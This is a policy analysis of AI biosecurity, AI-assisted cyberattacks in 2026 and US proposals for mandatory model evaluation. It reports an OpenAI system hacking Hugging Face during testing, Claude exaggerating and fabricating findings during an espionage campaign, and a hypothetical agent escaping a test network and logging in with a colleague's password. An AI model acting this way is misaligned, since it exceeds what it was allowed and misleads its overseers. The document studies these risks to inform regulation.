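The duties Van Hollen wants for AI developers could mean testing models for biological weapons risks before release, filtering dangerous requests and watching for suspicious users. All three are hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't see what they ask or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals.

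In arguing for testing models in batches every six months, METR assumes that the developer can tighten safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. It says this assumption fails for releases that cannot be rolled back. An open-weight model therefore has to be tested before release, and someone needs the power to act on a bad result. A law that required only testing and publication of the results would do little to reduce the risk from such models.

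| Measure | What it makes harder | If the attacker uses an open-weight model | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by DNA sellers | Getting materials | Works the same, though AI-altered sequences may get past old software | Required for purchases by federal grantees; bills would extend it |
| Filters and monitoring by AI developers | Getting advice and fixing mistakes | Fails, because the user controls the copy | Mostly company policy |
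| Testing before release | Getting advice and fixing mistakes | Helps only if a bad result can delay or change the release | Voluntary under the September accord |
| Leaving dangerous data out of training | Designing new viruses | Helps, but further training can undo part of it | Developer's choice |
| Vaccines and hospital readiness | Causing mass casualties | Works the same | The Budd–Markey bills would require planning |

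Screening DNA orders can work even when a customer has used an open-weight model, because the seller doesn't need to know whether the advice came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. If Congress could pass only one measure against biological weapons, the best choice would be a law requiring DNA sellers to screen orders from all customers. It would also be the least disputed, because DNA companies, AI companies and members of both parties already support it.

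Duties on AI developers would still help catch people whom DNA screening misses or catches late. A DNA seller sees a customer only when an order arrives, which may be late in a project, and never sees someone who works without synthetic DNA. Anthropic noticed suspicious scientists while they were still asking questions. Certified DNA suppliers must now report flagged orders, but AI companies can decide for themselves whether to report suspicious users. Van Hollen could ask for a similar reporting duty on AI developers. The law would have to define "suspicious" clearly, because legitimate researchers ask about pathogens every day.

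## How has AI changed cyberattacks, and what could a law require?

AI has made familiar kinds of cyberattack faster and cheaper, and attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it saw. Many attackers use models that no American company controls. A law requiring the organisations that run essential services to secure their systems would therefore protect people better than new rules on who may use an American model, although Congress could pass both.

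"Cyberattacks" in Van Hollen's video could mean any of three problems. The first is that people use AI to break into computer systems. The second is that AI finds software flaws that defenders have to fix before someone exploits them. The third is that a model can attack without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's system did when it hacked Hugging Face in July. That case is mainly about a developer's responsibility for its own system, and laws aimed at outside attackers would do little about it.

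### From one spying campaign to a free tool

The best-documented early case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's model Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

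Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate partly on the number and speed of requests, so it indicates who did the work better than who supplied the skill. Claude also slowed the group down because people had to check its results. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work.

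Anthropic could at least intervene. Over ten days it banned the group's accounts as it found them, warned victims and brought in the authorities.

By the following autumn, many attackers no longer depended on a company that could cut them off in this way. They were using ARTEX, a free program that directs an AI model through an intrusion. Security specialists use such programs for penetration testing, in which an organisation asks them to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed.

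In its alert of 13 November, the FBI said attackers had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with "minimal technical expertise" could attack several organisations at once. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on customers of a cloud backup service gave access to more than 2,250 accounts further down the supply chain. The security company CrowdStrike said one Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If CrowdStrike and Anthropic count breaches in roughly the same way, that is many times the number in the 2025 campaign.

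These figures cover only successful intrusions, so they are little help in estimating how often such attacks fail. They are still more useful to Congress than a benchmark score because they describe what attackers did to real organisations with models anyone could get.

ARTEX's developer took down its public page on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

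### How large is the rise?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, some of which knocked services offline or let attackers into their systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

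The American equivalent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), followed with a warning on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but gave no total.

On 5 December the FBI publicly warned that hackers were using AI in several stages of an attack with limited human involvement. It had seen such campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning came amid reports of break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China who used ARTEX, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers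 automate attacks on US targets*, citing *The New York Times*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

Japan has published the clearest numbers. Companies there must report a breach of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, says the regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, after fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives totals of 163 for May and 303 for September. That is about 5 a day in May, 10 in September and 52 in early October.

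The 830 reports may represent fewer than 830 attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. In October, a single attack on a Japanese cloud provider disabled services for 495 companies and local governments, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. It is also unknown how many of the 830 involved AI. The Japanese regulator counts breaches, and AI's role is an inference from their speed and timing.

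Clients of the insurance firm Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The rise coincided with the appearance of free tools such as ARTEX. AI probably had a lot to do with the increase, but nobody can yet say whether it accounts for half of it or nearly all of it.

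### Old weaknesses, found faster

The British and American agencies agree that attackers are mostly doing what they did before, only faster and against more targets. CISA said the new tools change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC said attackers were relying on guessable passwords, systems that nobody should have left open to the internet, and other results of years of neglect, rather than on known software flaws that someone had failed to fix, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

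The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is encouraging, but attackers take the easiest way in. If organisations closed off the easy routes, some attackers would give up and others would use AI to look for harder ones. The NCSC's finding is about the attacks of autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how well the same practices would work against more capable models.

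There is already at least one exception. In June, Google (2026) told a House hearing that it had caught a criminal using AI to develop an attack on a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Good security can limit the damage from such an attack, but there is no patch to install.

Speed also matters because attackers can act before defenders decide how to respond. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security (*ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. He also thinks that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while AI agents are cheap enough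 to closely examine a small organisation's forgotten web pages and old software.

Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Organisations could leave a weakness unfixed for years because an attacker was unlikely to find it, a gamble that AI has made much riskier.

### More flaws to fix

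AI helps defenders find flaws too, often before attackers do. The turning point for many officials was Anthropic's model Mythos, which found vulnerabilities that people had missed for as long as 27 years. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell reportedly called the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to an emergency meeting about the model, according to *The AI that found 27-year-old vulnerabilities no human ever caught before* (Angelo, 2026).

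Each discovery helps only once someone fixes the flaw and everyone who uses the software installs the fix. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). Researchers and companies have publicly disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, of which attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. An organisation that knew which flaws mattered could safely leave most of the others for later, but it often can't know in advance.

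Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers that a flaw existed. In November Google warned that attackers were using AI to study software updates, identify the flaws they repaired and build attacks that exploit those flaws, all without human involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Waiting a month to install an update is therefore more dangerous than before.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, said in an August letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories sell security products, which gives them a reason to warn of attacks, but the autumn figures suggest that the companies were right about the timing.

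### Did AI cause the November outages?

Van Hollen posted his video at the end of a week of technology failures at large American institutions. Many people suspected that an attack or AI had caused them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that if the failures were all a coincidence, it was the greatest "in the history of the world".

The explanations below come from the organisations and officials involved, as reported by Cyprus Mail, International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) and The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*.

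| Start date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, in more than 70 countries | A dormant software defect, extra traffic and failed safeguards |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications, which led to a nationwide halt to departures | A bad router installation in Arkansas |
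| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and some access to accounts | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Routine maintenance; later, patches for a flaw that AI had found |

None of the five has reported evidence of an attack. Marcus Rogers, a cyber forensics specialist at Purdue University, objected that organisations were ruling out an attack while saying they didn't know the cause. That was a fair complaint on 17 November, but Microsoft and the FAA have since given detailed accounts, and neither involves an attacker.

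Neither incident involved a rushed security patch. Microsoft traced its defect to a July update. The defect did no harm until Teams traffic moved onto servers already short of capacity, with roughly 14% of it offline for unrelated reasons, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The company said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". At the FAA, a technician was installing a router as part of an upgrade and didn't know that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. The resulting flood of data disrupted 17 of the 22 regional air traffic control centres. The contractor, L3Harris, blames incompatible routers, but neither explanation involves AI.

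Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the NSA's outage came from patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Someone had used AI to find the flaw the month before, and it could have let hackers take control of servers remotely. Clayton said that as organisations upgrade, their systems are "not coming back as expected in all cases".

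It is unclear whether JPMorgan's outage came from fixing flaws that AI had found. An FBI official traced the outage to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, but neither the official nor the bank said whether it was a security fix. The *Washington Sun* reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that AI had found the flaws they were fixing, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify it. Bank regulators are investigating.

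A named official has blamed only one of the five outages on a flaw found by AI, and the two that did the most visible damage had other causes. Clayton also told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. AI may still have made such failures more likely. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that companies and agencies now have to fix many flaws at once on systems that can't cope with the pace. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, said that emergency patches often go in within hours, without full testing.

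### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some repairs will take years. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. They said the public faced no immediate threat. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they had told the US government and were withholding their methods. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned, and the NSA has urged operators of national security systems to speed up theirs. In separate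 papers that week, Anthropic reported results that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although it found no practical threat and still considers them among the strongest available, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

### Reporting attacks

Hacking is already a crime, and tougher sentences do little against someone in another country. Japan and South Korea both passed new laws after recent breaches, and The Straits Times judged them inadequate partly because so many attackers are abroad. Congress has more power over AI companies, software makers and the organisations that attackers target.

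The simplest duty would be to report attacks. Japan required its companies to do so and could therefore show that attacks were surging, whereas CISA could say only that there had been "numerous" incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already directs CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Congress could add a question about signs of AI use to those reports and require CISA to publish monthly totals.

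Reports from victims can warn others sooner, whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight one or a stolen account, though they don't prevent attacks by themselves. Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and the FBI issued its alert in mid-November.

If Congress required AI companies to report users they suspected of seeking biological weapons, it could cover hacking in the same law. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 campaign voluntarily, about two months after detecting it, and a less scrupulous company might have banned the accounts and told no one. The law could also require companies to report discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses, so that the government didn't have to rely on their good judgement. As with biology, though, a reporting requirement would miss anyone using an open-weight model.

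### Checking customers

Congress could require AI companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must, before giving them powerful hacking tools. This might have hindered the 2025 campaign, whose operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. A spy agency can set up a convincing front company, but that takes time and leaves records.

The check would do much less against the attackers of autumn 2026. The NCSC found that they were pairing their tools with cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers. Anyone can download an open-weight model without a check, and a reseller may pass one and then sell access to people who wouldn't. Other attackers steal access from customers who would already have passed the check. Amazon found a large campaign in which attackers stole the digital keys that customers use to reach AI models, then used those keys to pay for the AI that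 searched for more.

Customer checks would therefore have to continue after sign-up. A law could forbid unauthorised resale. It could also require companies to watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses a model and to cancel stolen keys quickly. The same duties could apply to American cloud companies that rent out computers for running open-weight models. Attackers could still go to a foreign provider, so these rules would hinder attackers more than stop them. The rules would also burden honest users, since security researchers make many of the same requests as criminals.

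The NCSC predicted some of this in a forecast of the threat up to 2027. It expected AI to improve existing techniques more than create new ones, and capable open-source models to lower the barriers for attackers.

### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access means letting defenders use a powerful new model before everyone else can. OpenAI already does some of this with Daybreak, and Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through a programme called Glasswing. Congress could require a period of early access for any model with exceptional hacking skill, and could decide who must be included. Without such a requirement, companies may choose large customers and leave out a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or a rural hospital's only technician.

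A head start for defenders works against all attackers, because they can't exploit a fixed flaw even with an open-weight model or a stolen account. But it lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and it helps only if defenders can fix flaws as fast as the model finds them. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy event that one company with early access to Mythos now faces many more new flaws needing urgent patches than the roughly 50 it had two years earlier.

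Someone therefore has to decide which flaws to fix first. President Trump's June executive order created a clearinghouse, Golden Eagle, for sharing information about flaws that AI finds, according to Claims Journal (2026). A law could make it permanent and require developers to send it their most serious discoveries. The law could also pay for staff to help small software projects write fixes. Without that help, early access could mostly add to the list of known but unfixed flaws.

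### Patching faster without breaking things

A CISA directive on patching already requires federal civilian agencies to rank updates by risk. Congress could extend a similar requirement to private operators of critical infrastructure. The ranking is essential because a rule that every organisation must install every patch within a few days would have required operators to deal with more than 1,200 Microsoft fixes in November alone, most of them for flaws that attackers may never use. Such a rule would also make outages like the NSA's more likely.

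A better rule would set short deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are already exploiting, or could easily exploit on systems open to the internet, and longer deadlines for the rest. It could let operators disconnect a vulnerable system when they can't patch it safely in time. It could also require essential services to have a tested way to undo an update that goes wrong.

Like early access, faster patching works whichever model the attacker has. But many of the recent attacks didn't depend on missing patches. A hospital could install every update the day it came out, and an attacker could still get in through an old account with a weak password.

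### Security duties on essential services

This is why Congress should put the most effort into basic security at hospitals, water systems, banks, power companies and the firms that supply them. CISA's advice is a reasonable starting point for what a law could require:

- keep as few systems as possible open to the internet
- use login methods that a fake website can't steal
- give each account only the access it needs
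- divide networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything

CISA also recommends naming people with the authority to contain an attack, which would help with the hour of indecision Roth described. A law could require someone to be on duty with the power to disconnect a system without first finding a senior executive.

A law could also sensibly require regular penetration tests, which Switzerland's agency recommends. Organisations need to know what an attacker using programs like ARTEX would find, which is a reason not to ban those programs outright. A ban would also do little about the copies already in circulation.

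Britain is moving in this direction with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* calls the country's biggest update to cyber regulation in years. The bill extends regulation to new sectors and gives the government powers to act. Suppliers matter as much as operators, because the attack on the Japanese cloud provider stopped a frozen food distributor's shipments to 1,200 business partners and took down a police headquarters' website.

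The main objection is cost. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026), many energy companies run old equipment that wasn't designed to connect to the internet. Replacing it takes years. A small water utility may have no security staff. If Congress imposed duties without funding them, some operators would fill in the forms and change very little. As an appropriator, Van Hollen could attach funding to the duties.

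Regulators would also need enough inspectors. According to a 3 June letter to Bessent, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the administration sharply cut the number of bank examiners just as AI was making attacks on banks more dangerous. Banks already face more security supervision than most industries. If the government can't staff that supervision, it will struggle to inspect thousands of hospitals and water systems, and Congress would do better to start with the operators whose failure would hurt the most people.

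## What would mandatory independent evaluation of AI companies involve?

Under a mandatory scheme, outsiders would test AI models for dangerous abilities and inspect how companies build, guard and use them. When Van Hollen spoke, no federal law required either. Several proposals in Congress would, and they differ mainly over who evaluates the companies and what the government can do about a bad result. Some would put the main check just before a model goes on sale. That is probably too late, because an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's own testing.

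### The rules in November 2026

The federal government already tests frontier models, but only if the companies agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI*. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order adding a voluntary review, which Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes as focused on cybersecurity. A company can give the government access to a top model up to 30 days before release, but no law requires it to.

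Outsiders know little about how these reviews work. The White House gave an outline of the framework to a few technology companies, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The government did use a binding power that summer, though Congress had not written it for AI safety. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

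Five Democratic senators complained about this in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) calls the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warns that it could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. The senators also objected to the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Even people who dislike regulation have a good reason to support a statute, because the government could already order companies to withdraw a model, and with a law they would at least know in advance what could lead to such an order.

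The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has more to do with outside evaluation. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Each company promised four things:

1. controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
2. an internal team to check that those controls work
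3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure someone fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet and write the standards themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. However, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Van Hollen could fairly cite that line to the companies that signed the accord.

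On 3 December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place, and a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. No agency can fine a company solely for missing a deadline.

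The binding safety duties are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit, but developers must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. New York's attorney general will enforce it.

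Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The legislators behind all three state laws have since also asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. The legislators presumably don't think their own laws are enough.

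### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a model can do, such as break into a network or help with a biological task, while an audit checks what the company does. Auditors might read access records, interview engineers, find out who can copy the model's trained parameters, and check whether anyone responds to alarms from monitoring systems.

The July incident shows why a law needs both tests and audits. A good test could have revealed that OpenAI's models were excellent at hacking, but the failure was in the containment around them, which an auditor would examine.

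Audits can also cover models that a company never sells, which Van Hollen seemed to want in his letter of 22 November. In a September letter to the Senate, more than a dozen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, similarly asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

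### Which companies, and which risks?

The easiest way to decide which companies a law covers is to set numerical thresholds. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company can work out both numbers before it starts training. But they are poor measures of danger, and small biology models would fall far below the computing threshold.

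Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, which he introduced in July, would instead cover models based on their abilities. It would apply to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A new board at NIST would write the tests for deciding which models meet this definition. Ability is closer to what Congress cares about, but a company may have to test a model to learn whether it must submit the model for testing.

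A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models must be registered, and a short screening test to decide which of those need a full evaluation. Specialised biology models could have a separate, much lower threshold for computing power.

The proposals cover many of the same risks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents escaping secure test environments, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. The list is reasonable and includes both threats Van Hollen named. Congress has good reasons to worry about fraud and child safety too, but adding them to the same evaluation would use up the time of already scarce evaluators.

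### When would the evaluators come in?

Warner's bill would require companies to hand over a model at least 21 days before it enters commerce. That might be early enough if the danger is that the model helps strangers commit crimes, since they can't use it before then. But it is too late if the danger is that the model gets out of the laboratory, because the company's engineers will already have been running it for weeks or months.

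Labs produce new versions of their models constantly, so an outside evaluation of every version would be impractical. Evaluators could instead inspect the containment before a lab runs a new generation of agents, and return when something important changes. Someone would have to define which changes are important. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write criteria for "substantial" changes to a model and "material" changes to a company's safety framework, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office.

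### How much would they see?

Evaluators who use a model through the public website mostly learn how good its filters are. To learn what the model itself can do, they need a version without filters, like the one Active Site had in its laboratory trial. Some tests also require access to the trained parameters, and auditors need internal documents and people who are free to answer questions.

Warner's bill would give the NSA a model's parameters and details of how it runs, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That is deep access, but each extra copy of a model is another that could be stolen. A foreign spy who couldn't get into Anthropic might get into a small auditing firm. A law could let evaluators do the most sensitive work on the company's own machines, or in a secure government facility, without taking a copy.

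Publishing a full report on how a model helps with a cyberattack would help attackers, and companies also worry about what rivals could learn. When METR used access to internal data to assess Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator should see the unredacted version, while the public should get the result, a description of the tests, and a statement from the evaluator on whether the redacted material would change a reader's conclusions.

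### Who picks and pays the evaluator?

Under the accord, the company does both. The FRONTIER Act would keep private evaluators but require them to hold a federal licence. Warner would use the NSA, while Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut would use the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories.

Government testers have a large advantage in biology and nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, as Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University pointed out at a summer hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes his testimony that government "has biologists, it has nuclear weapons experts". Cantwell agreed and argued against letting companies certify themselves.

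Government testers are not necessarily independent, though. An administration could go easy on a company it likes or use a safety finding to punish one it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February came only months before the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend its models. Even if the two events were unrelated, it is easy to see why a company would want an evaluator outside the executive branch.

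A good compromise would be for companies to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to assign the evaluators. Private firms could then do most of the work, government specialists could handle the classified parts, and no evaluator would lose a client for reporting unfavorable results.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a large American lab plans a model to replace its current best one. The steps below combine parts of several proposals.

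1. Before training starts, the planned computing power crosses the threshold. The lab registers the model and files its safety plan. An assigned auditor checks who will be able to copy the trained parameters and finds that 40 people can, of whom perhaps 10 need to.
2. Halfway through training, the lab's own tests show that the model has become much better at finding software flaws. Under the plan, that result brings in the outside evaluator early.
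3. The lab wants its engineers to start using the model as an agent. The evaluator first puts it on a closed network and watches for traffic going out. The agent finds a route through a server that downloads software updates. The lab closes the route, and the evaluator repeats the test.
4. During internal use, the agent picks up a colleague's password from a shared file and logs in to a system it has no business in. It does no damage. The lab reports the incident to the regulator within 72 hours and changes how it stores passwords.
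5. A month before release, the evaluator tests two versions, one without filters and the one that customers will get. The first can break into most of the test networks. The filters stop most of the requests that would lead to this, but a determined tester gets past them in two days.
6. The lab and the regulator now have to decide what to do about that result. The lab could release the model only to vetted security specialists, improve the filters and test again, or go ahead.
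7. After release, the evaluator tests the model again whenever the lab changes it substantially or outsiders build a tool that makes it much more capable.

Warner's bill would leave the release decision at step 6 to the lab. The NSA would "share relevant guidance", according to the bill as quoted by King & Spalding, but the lab could release the model anyway. The law firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Other proposals would let the government stop the release, but only for a catastrophic risk. A model that a skilled person can misuse after two days' work might not meet that threshold.

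For an open-weight model, the filters tested at step 5 would be irrelevant and step 7 would come too late.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Notable feature | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, July | The NSA, with tests from a NIST board | Company hands over the model 21 days before release | Guidance, which the company can decline |
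| Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, July | Private organisations with a federal licence | Serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate talks, September | Government auditors | Companies must show reasonable precautions on request | Blocking a release through federal court, under discussion |
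| Cantwell's framework, October | Government and independent experts | Continuous testing, with audits before release | Developers must meet federal safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators who need no licence | Overrides some state laws | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | No release before testing | Fines of $1 million a day for companies that don't comply |

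Cantwell's framework comes closest to what Van Hollen asked for, because it includes testing models and auditing whether developers meet federal safeguards. It would also give evaluators whatever access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. But it is a six-part outline and would need much drafting.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much further along and would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Licensed organisations would assess companies' practices and how companies respond to the risks they find, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could impose restrictions, and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that ignored them. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for audits, called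 the act "meaningfully better" than the two sponsors' June draft in a statement republished by Capitol Releases.

The bill's weakness is that companies would have to report incidents the government had little power to act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four events that count as a "critical safety incident" need not involve any harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's parameters, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Under the post's interpretation, loss of control covers any escape from a test environment. A company might therefore have to report ten small escapes in a year, but the secretary could suspend its work only if one of them amounted to an imminent catastrophe. The bill would be better with an intermediate power, such as ordering a company to fix its containment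 before running more agents.

Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The same month, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act.

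The Senate negotiators' idea is looser. John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a developer's products and ask the developer to prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Such a standard can adapt as the technology changes, but nobody will know how to meet it until a court or regulator defines it.

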